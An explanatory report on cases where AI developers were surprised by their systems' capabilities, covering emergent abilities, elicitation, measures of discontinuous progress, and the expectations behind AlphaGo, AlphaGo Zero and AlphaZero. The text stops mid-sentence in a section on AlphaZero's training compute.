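# When AI systems surprised the people who trained them: cases from AlphaGo to 2026

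## What it means for a developer to be surprised by a capability

Developers have often reported that an AI system could do something they had not expected, or could do it sooner than they had expected. The builders of a Go program may find that it plays better than they thought it would, but they were training it to play Go, so only its level of skill is surprising. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example of a different kind of surprise. Researchers found that existing language models became much better at mathematics, without further training, when the user told them to "think step by step".

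In this report, a capability is something a system can do at a stated level, such as beating a Go professional or adding three-digit numbers. Developers are the people who trained the system, and they are surprised when what it can do differs from what they expected. To establish that they were surprised, we need to know when the capability appeared, what about it was unexpected, and what the developers believed beforehand. Such surprises are possible because developers train the system rather than program each ability by hand.

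### How training works, and why nobody lists the abilities

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units. The connections between units have adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out random. During training, a computer feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, and measures the mismatch as a single number, the loss. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

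For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in ten gives 2.3, and a probability of one gives zero. Developers track the average loss over a large amount of text.

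They call this first and usually largest stage pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. For a Go program, it can come from winning the game. To find out what the trained system can do, developers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

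Developers train a model to lower its loss or win more games, and neither objective specifies which skills it should learn. CSET describes the specifics of what a new model can do as "discovered, not designed". *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023) gives a plausible account of how models acquire these skills. A reader can better predict what a character in a story will say next by working out what the character wants and which events the character knows about. The same skill lowers a language model's loss, so training favours weights that provide it. Nolfi compares this with evolution, which produced walking and flying as side effects of replication, and with a robotic hand that acquired dexterous ways of turning objects through being trained to solve a Rubik's cube.

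Nolfi also suspects that a model learning from text can't acquire abilities beyond those of the humans who wrote it, whereas a system that learns Go by trial and error has no such limit. This hypothesis applies only to predicting human text, and developers now add so much reinforcement learning afterward that it offers limited reassurance about current models.

The loss is quite predictable. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate it to the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power, and the fit holds over several orders of magnitude. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this regularity with the irregular arrival of particular skills, comparing the loss to seasonal averages and the skills to daily weather. Suppose, for illustration,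 that answers to sums account for one token in a million. If a model goes from giving the right answer a probability under 1% to near certainty, the loss on those tokens falls by about 5, but the average loss falls by only 0.000005, so nobody watching the average would notice that the model had learned to add. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists the unpredictable arrival of new capabilities among the technical reasons why AI risks are hard to manage.

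### Where a capability can first appear

A capability's onset is when it first appears or when someone first notices it. This can happen during a single training run, between a smaller model and a larger one, or after release.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies Pythia, a family of small open language models whose makers saved copies at 154 points during training. It covers five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each. One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared once in the prompt. The probability the model gave to the right answer stayed very small, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The timing of the jump depended on the starting point, and in some of the smaller models it never happened. All ten models learned the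 task at each of the two largest sizes, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

The team traced the jump to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier word counts in predicting the next one. When they copied attention patterns from after the jump into the version of the model saved just before it, most of the missing performance appeared. The timing depends partly on the model's initial random numbers, so a developer who knows the size of the model and the data still cannot predict the training step at which the jump will happen. For a fixed task, those numbers seem to matter less as models grow. But these are tiny models on tiny tasks, and no company trains its largest model ten times to see how much the timing varies.

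Most of the literature calls onset between models an emergent ability, meaning one that is near chance level in smaller models and well above it in larger ones. The standard example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in 2020. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, a 13-billion version got 8%, and the full 175-billion version got 80%. Because there are no measurements between the last two sizes, a thirteenfold increase, the figures show that the ability arrived somewhere in that interval but give little evidence of how suddenly.

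After a model's release, people can get better at elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools or further training that make a model show what it can do, while the released weights stay the same. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys such techniques and estimates how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. For most techniques it was more than five times as much, and for some more than twenty. The fine-tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. Scaffolding, the software that developers wrap around a model, can even matter more than a model's size. *AI4AI at Test-Time*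 (2026) found that the small model GPT-5.4-mini, inside the best scaffold that stronger models had built for it, beat the much larger GPT-5.4 without a scaffold on all four benchmarks.

A poor score before release is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask. A good score after elaborate prompting is harder to interpret. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can add, and that will multiply correctly if the prompt explains and demonstrates at length how to multiply by repeated adding. Researchers have no agreed way to tell whether such a prompt reveals an ability or teaches one. For some capabilities, the answer determines when the capability appeared and whether the original developers missed anything.

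### What the surprise is about

A developer may be surprised by an ability's existence, its timing, its strength, or the public's response to it. One event can involve several of these surprises, but evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

A language model accepts any input, so its developers can be surprised to learn that a capability exists at all. Ganguli and colleagues point out that even after training a model, its creators may not know most of what it can do, since an ability stays hidden until someone happens to supply an input that calls for it. Their example is AI Dungeon, a game whose makers fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic.

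Being surprised by an ability's timing or strength presupposes that somebody already had the ability in mind. The two are often the same surprise measured in different units. If a program's rating has been rising by 50 points a year and comes out 200 points above the forecast, its developers can say that it is 200 points stronger than expected or that it is four years early. This conversion works only while progress is steady.

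A developer can know a system's capabilities thoroughly and still be surprised by its public reception, such as the size of its audience. According to *Emergence* (2025), the release of ChatGPT surprised both the public and AI researchers, some of whom had thought such capabilities were a decade away or impossible. This is evidence about people outside OpenAI, and it does not show what the company's own staff expected the model to be able to do.

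### Evidence of what developers expected

Records of what people believed beforehand vary widely in quality. The best is a dated forecast made before anyone knew the outcome, because it specifies the ability and the date, and nobody can adjust it afterwards. If it includes a probability, it also shows how surprising the outcome was. Even for good forecasters, about one in twenty of the outcomes they give a 5% chance will happen, so a collection of surprising cases can include some that don't reflect poor forecasting. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, has run forecasting competitions with real money at stake, and CSET reports that the predictions from 2021 fell far short of what language models achieved on certain tasks by 2022. Those forecasts show that the participants were surprised, but they count as developer surprise only where a participant was also training the models in question.

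The next kind of evidence is a bet or design decision made at the time. Committing money or engineering effort makes a belief harder to fake, but the reader has to infer the belief from the act. A team that arranges a match against a champion presumably thinks it has a chance, though it may also think a defeat would be instructive. A team that releases a model without testing for some skill probably did not expect the skill, unless it lacked time to test for it.

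Text written at the time of the result is weaker evidence still, because its writers already know what happened. Ganguli and colleagues tested whether GPT-3-like models could recommend products or films without special training, and wrote that the models "surprisingly" got better at this as they grew larger. This is fair evidence that the team had not taken the result for granted, but poor evidence of what they would have predicted, because "surprisingly" is common in research papers and makes a finding sound more worth publishing.

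Later recollection ranks last as evidence of surprise, because someone describing earlier expectations already knows the outcome, and memory tends to drift towards what actually happened. Second-hand accounts are weaker still. Nolfi writes that the range of abilities in language models surprised even their developers, and cites the paper that introduced GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers wrote that paper after seeing the results, so the claim needs support from an older source before it can count for much.

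The ranking works poorly for surprise that an ability exists at all, because nobody can forecast an ability they haven't thought of. When the record contains no forecast, the developers may have considered the ability and thought it remote, or they may never have considered it. Better forecasting might help in the first case, but only broader testing would help in the second.

### A break in a trend is not the same as a surprise

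Whether a sudden jump on a graph is a surprise depends on what someone expected, though discussions of AI progress often treat the jump itself as the surprise. A developer may have had good private reasons to expect the jump, or may never have looked at the measurements.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), from a research group that studies the history of technology for its bearing on AI, gives a definition that involves nobody's state of mind. A technological discontinuity is progress far above what extrapolation would suggest, and its size is the number of years of past progress that arrived at once. If the last measurement was $m_0$ at time $t_0$, the new one is $m_1$ at time $t_1$, and progress had been running at a steady rate $r$, then the size in years is

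$$D = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0).$$

Suppose the last measurement, five years ago, was 600 units, the rate of progress was two units a year, and a new development reaches 800. The 200 extra units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large.

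On this measure, nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive. Their builders had spent years and a great deal of money trying to achieve that kind of jump. By contrast, many researchers remember AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, as the event that converted their field to neural networks. Yet AI Impacts found a discontinuity of less than ten years in its error rate, judged against the two previous years of the contest. Two years is a short baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if one assumes that ships had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if one fits a hyperbolic curve to the same history.

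The choice of what to measure can matter as much. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the dispute over emergent abilities, in which Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each digit of a three-digit answer right, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 12.5% of the time. At 90% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 73% of the time, so steady improvement on individual digits can look like a sudden jump when only whole answers are scored.

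This weakens the case that the models themselves changed abruptly. It is much weaker evidence that developers should have seen the abilities coming because, as CSET notes, researchers devised the smoother measures only after they had seen the jumps. Anwar and colleagues similarly note that a gradual measure allows prediction only if someone can identify it in advance. The word "emergence" has made these questions harder to discuss. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) observe in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that in complexity science the term refers to a system reorganising so that a new and simpler description of it becomes possible, and does not imply that the change was abrupt or surprised an observer.

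Measuring a discontinuity in years also requires a past rate of progress. Chess programs have one because testers have long given them Elo ratings, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts how often each wins. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years of progress. If every earlier model performed at chance on a task, there is no past progress to divide by, and the formula gives infinity. AI Impacts excludes such cases because every new kind of thing goes from zero to one at some point. An ability's first appearance therefore can't be measured in years, however much it surprised the people who found it.

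## AlphaGo: expert forecasts and the team's own bets

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat one of the world's strongest Go players. Testers had rated Go programs for decades, so we can say roughly how far ahead of the trend it was. Many people outside the company had also made forecasts, and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, later described a bet and a vote among its members.

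### Why Go resisted computers

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones. The usual approach to computer chess doesn't carry over. A chess program searches through possible sequences of moves and scores the resulting positions, largely by adding up the value of the pieces. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) gives roughly 40 possible moves per turn in chess and more than 250 in Go, so looking four moves ahead means about 2.6 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Scoring was the worse problem. A queen is worth more than a pawn in nearly any chess position, but a Go stone has little value of its own, and the value of a position depends on which groups of stones will survive. Strong players judge this partly by intuition, which nobody had managed to turn into a formula.

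From around 2005, programmers avoided the scoring problem by having the program play random legal moves for both sides until the game ended, repeat this many times, and use the share of wins as the position's score. If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time, and after move B only 54%, A looks better. Monte Carlo tree search uses these random games, or rollouts, to build a tree of moves. The program follows the tree from the current position to its edge, plays a rollout from there, adds the result to the totals of every position it passed through, and attaches one new position to the tree. It then repeats the process.

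It has to divide its rollouts between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. A common rule is to follow, at each branch, the move $i$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{w_i}{n_i} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of rollouts that have gone through the move, $w_i$ is how many of them it won, $N$ is the total for the position, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for neglected moves and shrinks as they receive rollouts. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most wins. A move with 65,000 wins out of 100,000 is a safer choice than one with 7 out of 10.

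Go programs that used random play improved quickly, and then the gains slowed. Go amateurs climb through kyu ranks and then dan ranks, and professionals have a separate dan scale above those. One amateur rank is worth about one stone, or one free move at the start. In early 2014 the program Crazy Stone beat a top professional with a four-stone head start, which Schaeffer and his co-authors took as the level of a very strong amateur.

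### The networks DeepMind added

According to Hurley, in *Where does AlphaGo go now?*, the project began in 2013 with Silver and Aja Huang. Neural networks had recently become good at classifying photographs, and the pair wanted to know whether one could pick a good move from a Go position. In December 2014 they and their colleagues released a preprint describing a network trained on a database of expert games to predict the next move. It was right 55.2% of the time, better than any earlier move predictor, and it chose a move within milliseconds without searching.

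AlphaGo combined a network of this kind with tree search. Its policy network gives each possible move a probability. The team trained it on 30 million moves from human games, then improved it by reinforcement learning through self-play, in which it played against versions of itself. *AlphaGo tutorial slides* report that the improved network beat the one trained only on human games 80% of the time. The value network, trained on 30 million games of self-play, estimates who will win from a given position. The slides describe it as the first strong evaluation function for Go, something "previously thought impossible". That fairly described expert opinion. A 2012 textbook chapter on reinforcement learning had argued that the method could hardly work well for Go because it was so difficult to learn an accurate value for each position.

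During search, AlphaGo follows the move $a$ from position $s$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, $P$ is the policy network's probability for it, and $N$ is how often the search has tried it. The policy network thus narrows the search by steering it first toward plausible moves, and its influence fades as results come in. At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo scores a position by mixing the result of one fast rollout with the value network's estimate, a kind of evaluation that programmers had been unable to write by hand.

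### What people outside DeepMind expected

In 1997, after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told The New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years or even longer to beat humans at Go. Smithsonian Magazine repeated the remark when AlphaGo won. The reporter also went back to Hut, who admitted in the Deccan Herald that he had been "way off".

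Feng-hsiung Hsu, a key designer of Deep Blue, was more hopeful. In 2007 he proposed tackling Go with Deep Blue's brute-force approach, according to Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game*. Computers later mastered Go, but with a method that examines far fewer positions and evaluates them better.

The audience made an embarrassing forecast about Go at a June 2012 conference for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, where 33 winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, were due to attend. A moderator asked when computers would win at Go and counted down in steps of ten years. At "less than 10 years" one person raised a hand, and others laughed. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, had answered first and warned against optimism. He recalled a similar poll at a chess event around 1980, in which everyone but him had been far too hopeful. He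 had predicted 2011 for chess, but Deep Blue won in 1997.

This poll is weak evidence that the leaders of the field were all wrong. Some people seem to have heard "90 years" as "within 90 years" and others as "about 90 years from now". A fair number raised their hands at ten years. Someone who expected a win in eight years could have been among them, then lowered their hand at "less than 10", thinking the moderator meant something much sooner. Many people never raised a hand. The audience was still too pessimistic, since AlphaGo beat a professional three years and four months later, but nobody can say by how much.

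In 2016, reporters most often quoted the forecast of Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. After the program's win in early 2014, he guessed that machines would need about ten more years to beat the best players without a head start. In July 2014, Schaeffer and his co-authors, who had built a strong Go program, wrote only that programs would "eventually" match grand masters. One writer on computer games had predicted 2035, and admitted the error in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, explaining that the forecast had not allowed for DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis deciding to work on Go.

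People who extended the trend made much better forecasts. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, projected the ratings forward and predicted superhuman play in about four years, which was one year too early. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said it would take five years at most. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) shows Go programs gaining about one stone a year for three decades, with faster hardware accounting for around half of that. Anyone could have used these figures to repeat Yamashita's projection. In mid-2012 the program Zen was ranked 5 dan on KGS, an online Go server, and the best humans were probably less than five stones stronger. At that rate, programs would catch up by 2017 or earlier.

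These good forecasts are also subject to selection bias. Miles Brundage, who was studying how to model AI progress, collected Yamashita's and Bowling's forecasts after AlphaGo's first victory to argue that the win was less sudden than it looked. Still, Yamashita's method was public and required no special insight into neural networks.

### What the team expected

Silver gave the fullest account of the team's expectations in a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman asked whether it had been surprising that a network could play at master level without search, and Silver called it "profoundly surprising". The team had bet on whether such a network could beat a dan-level human. A dan-level player who had joined the team played it and lost. When asked which side of the bet he had taken, Silver said he tended to be an optimist about deep learning.

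The wording comes from a machine-made transcript, which turns "dan level" into "down level", so the meaning is more reliable than the exact phrase. Silver was also agreeing with a suggestion in the question, six years after the event. The bet is better evidence, because someone had to take each side, so at least one person close to the project presumably expected the network to lose. It doesn't show that the whole team was surprised. Silver seems to have won the bet, and his surprise may have been closer to delight at an unlikely win.

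He says that after this result he regarded world-champion level as inevitable and wanted DeepMind to get there first. In his interview in Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, he similarly says he had felt that amateur dan strength from a network alone would mean it was "time to hit the accelerate button". The company then enlarged the project, which suggests that its managers expected success.

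In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, and won all five formal games. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a head start. Fan won two of five informal games played with less time per move. This version of AlphaGo ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. When DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, Hassabis told reporters that AlphaGo had been "stronger than perhaps we were expecting". In *Game over?*, a report for the news agency AFP, Le Roux (2016) wrote that the system had "surprised even its creators". Hassabis made his hedged remark after the match and gave no figure, so it is evidence of little more than mild surprise at AlphaGo's strength.

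By then DeepMind had already arranged to play Lee Sedol, the South Korean winner of 18 world titles, in March. Silver says that the team chose the date by estimating, from the speed of its own progress, when AlphaGo would pass the world champion. Scheduling the match therefore staked the company's reputation on that estimate. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, published six weeks before the first game, Silver said he had put no money on AlphaGo, but the team would be "very disappointed" to lose. In the same article, Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation gave each side a 50% chance. Schaeffer thought a program might beat the very best "within a year or two", but would have bet on the human in March.

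### The vote and the match

Just before the match, every member of the team held up fingers to show how many of the five games they expected AlphaGo to win. Silver remembers a wide spread of answers. He held up four because, he says, the team knew that in about one game in five AlphaGo developed what they called a delusion, a misreading of part of the board that could last for tens of moves. It was likely to lose those games, but otherwise it seemed to play far above any human.

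His reasoning fits a simple calculation. Suppose AlphaGo loses exactly the games in which it has a delusion, and each game has an independent one-in-five chance of one. Then the probabilities are:

| Result for AlphaGo | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | $0.8^5$ | 33% |
| 4–1 | $5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^4$ | 41% |
| 3–2 | $10 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8^3$ | 20% |
| Wins the match | sum of the above | 94% |

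On these assumptions, 4–1 is the most likely score, though its probability is below 50%, and the team could be fairly confident of winning the match. Silver's account is less reliable because he gave it four years later and it has him predicting the exact score. Nobody seems to have published the other members' votes. If the spread was as wide as he remembers, some of his colleagues expected a close match or a defeat, and a 4–1 win surprised them.

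AlphaGo won the first three games. Its move 37 in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line. Commentators thought the move was a mistake, and some wondered whether Huang, who was placing the stones, had put it in the wrong spot. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing there at one in 10,000. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that a hundred or so moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying the move changed his mind about whether AlphaGo was merely a machine.

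Under the search rule, a move with a probability of one in 10,000 gets almost no early simulations, so the search will settle on it only if the few that try it keep giving better results than the more probable moves. Move 37 shocked professional players, and the team could not have named it in advance, but the team had predicted moves of that sort in writing. Google's *AlphaGo*, a post from the January announcement, set out the goal to beat the best human players, "not just mimic them", and described how the program discovered strategies for itself. In the same week, Hassabis spoke of the amazing feeling of seeing "what new things it's going to invent".

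Lee won the fourth game after a brilliant stone at move 78 that AlphaGo had not predicted. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning collapsed, and it began to play strangely. Silver cancelled the next day's sightseeing so that the team could look for a bug, but they found none. For most of the final game, the team was convinced that AlphaGo was misjudging the position again, because it kept predicting a win in a position that looked bad to them. They saw that it had been right only in the last few moves. Once a program plays better than its developers, they can no longer easily tell a mistake from a good move they don't understand.

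Silver says his worst forecast was about the size of the audience. He had imagined that some people might care about the match, but he found crowds of journalists in Seoul and a hundred million people watching online. He decided he had been wrong by "several orders of magnitude". Hassabis now puts the audience at more than 200 million.

### Was it a decade early?

Silver and Hassabis wrote in *AlphaGo* (January 2016) that experts had predicted it would take at least another ten years for a computer to beat an elite professional. Ten years later, Hassabis still places the victory "a decade before many experts thought possible". Coulom was the expert whom reporters could name, and the win over Lee came about eight years earlier than he had guessed in early 2014. Toby Manning, who refereed the Fan Hui match, reported a similar feeling among Go players. But Brundage pointed out that nobody had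 surveyed the experts systematically, and he and others had said publicly, well before AlphaGo, that Coulom was too pessimistic. At a gathering about a year earlier, game AI specialists had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

Coulom also made his guess before the December 2014 preprint. Alex Irpan, who had spent two semesters on research into tree search, wrote the day after the announcement that AlphaGo impressed him greatly but did not surprise him. His reason was the preprint, which ended with a short experiment in combining the network with search. The experiment showed that the combination would help if somebody could make it fast enough, and Irpan thought the remaining work was clear from that point. He was surprised by one result in the AlphaGo paper, because he had assumed that all the new strength came from search. After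 self-play training, the policy network alone won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program. Earlier networks trained only on human games had won about 11%.

Rival programs were also improving with neural networks. During 2015 a team of one or two people at Facebook added them to a program called darkforest, and their best version gained two or three dan ranks within months, reaching a solid 5 dan. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly also because of neural networks. Google's announcement made one part of AlphaGo's advance look larger than it was by comparing its 57% accuracy in predicting human moves with a previous record of 44%. DeepMind's own preprint had reported 55.2% thirteen months earlier.

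Brundage argued that DeepMind's resources should also be taken into account. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while most Go programs were the work of one or two people or a university group. In the published tests, more hardware alone could raise AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2,200, amateur level, to well over 3,000, professional level. How sudden a result looks therefore depends partly on when someone first decides to spend money on it. Brundage inferred that if the same project had started ten or twenty years later, the program might have gone from amateur to superhuman in a single leap, and that ten or twenty years earlier the same algorithms would probably have fallen short.

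Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* takes the opposite view, calling AlphaGo's rise "stunning" and quite unlike that of chess machines, which took a dedicated team ten years. The trend figures are closer to Brundage's view. If the gap in mid-2012 was five stones, closing it at one stone a year would have taken five years. AlphaGo closed it in a little under four, so it was about one year ahead. Measured from Crazy Stone's win with a four-stone handicap in early 2014, AlphaGo made four years of progress in two. The ratings could be off by a stone or two either way, but no plausible correction would put AlphaGo ten years ahead. The date of superhuman play is also debatable. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts it in 2017, after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, which would make the old trend almost exactly right.

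Brundage's adjustments do less to excuse the forecasters than he suggests. A forecast about Go in 2014 was about what would actually happen, so it had to include the chance that a rich company would put a large team and hundreds of graphics processors on the game. Outsiders had little way of knowing that one would. DeepMind knew because it made the decision, and it had also seen its search-free network beat a dan-level player. This is the main reason to separate the public's surprise, which many experts shared, from that of Silver's team. The public was surprised by the timing, which the team's own work had determined. Apart from the early network, the team was mostly surprised by how well the system played.

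Brundage's last adjustment was for data. AlphaGo had first trained on a large collection of human games from the KGS server, and in early 2016 nobody knew how much of its strength depended on them. Hassabis said at a conference that DeepMind might try training it without human games.

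## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: learning from self-play in hours

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that had learned without any human games. In December it introduced AlphaZero, which used nearly the same method to learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. The team had said publicly that such a program was possible, but they underestimated how fast it would learn and how well it would play.

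### The self-play loop

AlphaGo had one network for choosing moves and another for judging positions. AlphaGo Zero uses a single network for both jobs, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move, written $\mathbf{p}$, and a number $v$, which estimates the result for the player to move on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Training repeats these steps:

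1. The program plays a game against itself. Its weights start out random, so its first games are close to random too.
2. Before each move, it runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations. The network's move probabilities steer the search, and its value estimates score the positions that the search reaches. AlphaGo Zero doesn't use random games for scoring, as earlier Go programs did.
3. The program counts how often the search tried each move, turns the counts into probabilities, written $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and picks its move according to them.
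4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The program stores each position with its search probabilities and the result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
5. A computer adjusts the weights on a sample of stored positions, moving the network's probabilities toward the search's and its value estimate toward the real result. The new network then plays the next games.

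The loss that the adjustment reduces is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the squared gap between the result and the network's estimate of it. The second is the sum, over all moves, of the search's probability times the logarithm of the network's probability, with the sign reversed. It is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The third term penalises large weights, which helps prevent the network from merely memorising its training positions. Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and the constant $c$ sets how heavy the penalty is.

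Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the search looks ahead and gives them 20%, 70% and 10%. The second term is then 1.14, and it would fall to 0.80 if the network matched the search. Suppose the network also valued the position at 0.1, nearly even, and the player went on to win. The first term is then $(1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.81$, and training raises the network's estimate for similar positions.

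Because the search looks ahead, it usually picks better moves than the network would alone. Training the network to imitate the search builds some of that advantage into its weights, so the next search starts from better suggestions. The network also learns to estimate value from the final results of games, which the rules determine. Without those results, the network and the search could reinforce each other's errors. Search still helped after training, raising the finished network's Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185.

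Earlier researchers had suggested that a program learning from self-play might cycle through the same strategies or forget what it had learned. To guard against this, AlphaGo Zero used a new network for self-play only after it had won 55% of its games against the best earlier one. AlphaZero dropped this check and still learned steadily.

### What Hassabis and Silver expected

On the morning after AlphaGo's first win over Lee Sedol in March 2016, Byford asked Hassabis about the program's reliance on human games (*DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*). Hassabis said that DeepMind planned to try pure self-play in the next few months and that he thought it would work. He expected training to take longer, "maybe a few months", because the program would start by playing randomly. He added that the team could have done this earlier, but it would not have made the program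 stronger.

Silver was less confident, by his own later account. In the 2020 podcast interview where he described the team's bet and vote, he recalled being unsure whether a self-taught program had even a 50–50 chance of matching the earlier system. He said this three years after the result, but Hassabis's forecast makes his memory more credible, since Hassabis was more optimistic and still didn't predict a stronger program.

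AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. Silver and colleagues write that, "surprisingly", it took just 36 hours to overtake the version that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match. It ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while its opponent used 48.

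This was far better than Hassabis's forecast, but he was talking about the AlphaGo of March 2016, and the team had since redesigned the network. To measure how much the design mattered, they trained four networks on the same set of games. A newer architecture added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two old networks into one added about 600 more. If those gains add up, the new design would win about 999 of 1,000 games against the old one. It might therefore have produced a 100–0 score even if the program had also learned from human games.

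AlphaGo Master gives a better test of whether human games helped, because it used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games. In January 2017, Master beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat Master 89–11. AlphaGo Zero's rating was 327 points higher, which predicts 87 wins in 100. Leaving out the human games therefore seems to have made the program stronger. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute this to the program no longer being constrained by the limits of human knowledge.

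The team was also surprised by something AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn. A ladder is a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, and it is one of the first things human players learn. AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only much later in training, after it had picked up many subtler ideas. The team had little reason to exaggerate its surprise at a weakness, so this remark is better evidence of real surprise than its "surprisingly" about the 36 hours. The delay also shows that developers can't safely assume a system will learn things in the same order as people.

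### From Go to chess and shogi

The team had some reasons to think that chess would be harder. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that their type of network suits Go because a pattern of stones works the same way anywhere on the board. In chess, what a pawn can do depends on its row. The best chess programs had also used alpha-beta search for at least four decades, examining possible sequences of moves and skipping those that could not affect the choice. Programs that used traditional Monte Carlo search had been much weaker.

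Silver also had a reason for optimism. In 2009 he helped develop Meep, a chess program that started with random weights, learned by self-play and won 13 of 15 games against international masters. But Meep used human-designed features to judge positions and relied on alpha-beta search, so its success was only partial evidence that a program could succeed without either.

AlphaZero used the same algorithm, network design and nearly all the same settings for the three games, with a separate network trained for each. The team measured when it passed the strongest existing programs (or, in Go, the version that beat Lee) by playing them at one second per move. They published the figures in the 2017 preprint and again a year later in Science, where Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, gave a very different time for Go:

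| Game | Program overtaken | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours, 300,000 steps | 4 hours, 300,000 steps |
| Shogi | Elmo | under 2 hours, 110,000 steps | 2 hours, 110,000 steps |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours, 165,000 steps | 30 hours, 74,000 steps |

Silver said in the podcast that the published shogi run was the team's first on that game. If so, they did not choose the best of many versions to report. Success on the first attempt also suggests that the Go and chess results were a good guide to a new board game, so a forecaster who had seen them should not have been very surprised by shogi.

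### Four hours on 5,000 chips

AlphaZero's four hours became famous, but they are a poor measure of how much computation it needed. During training, 5,000 TPUs produced the self-play games. Over four hours this comes to

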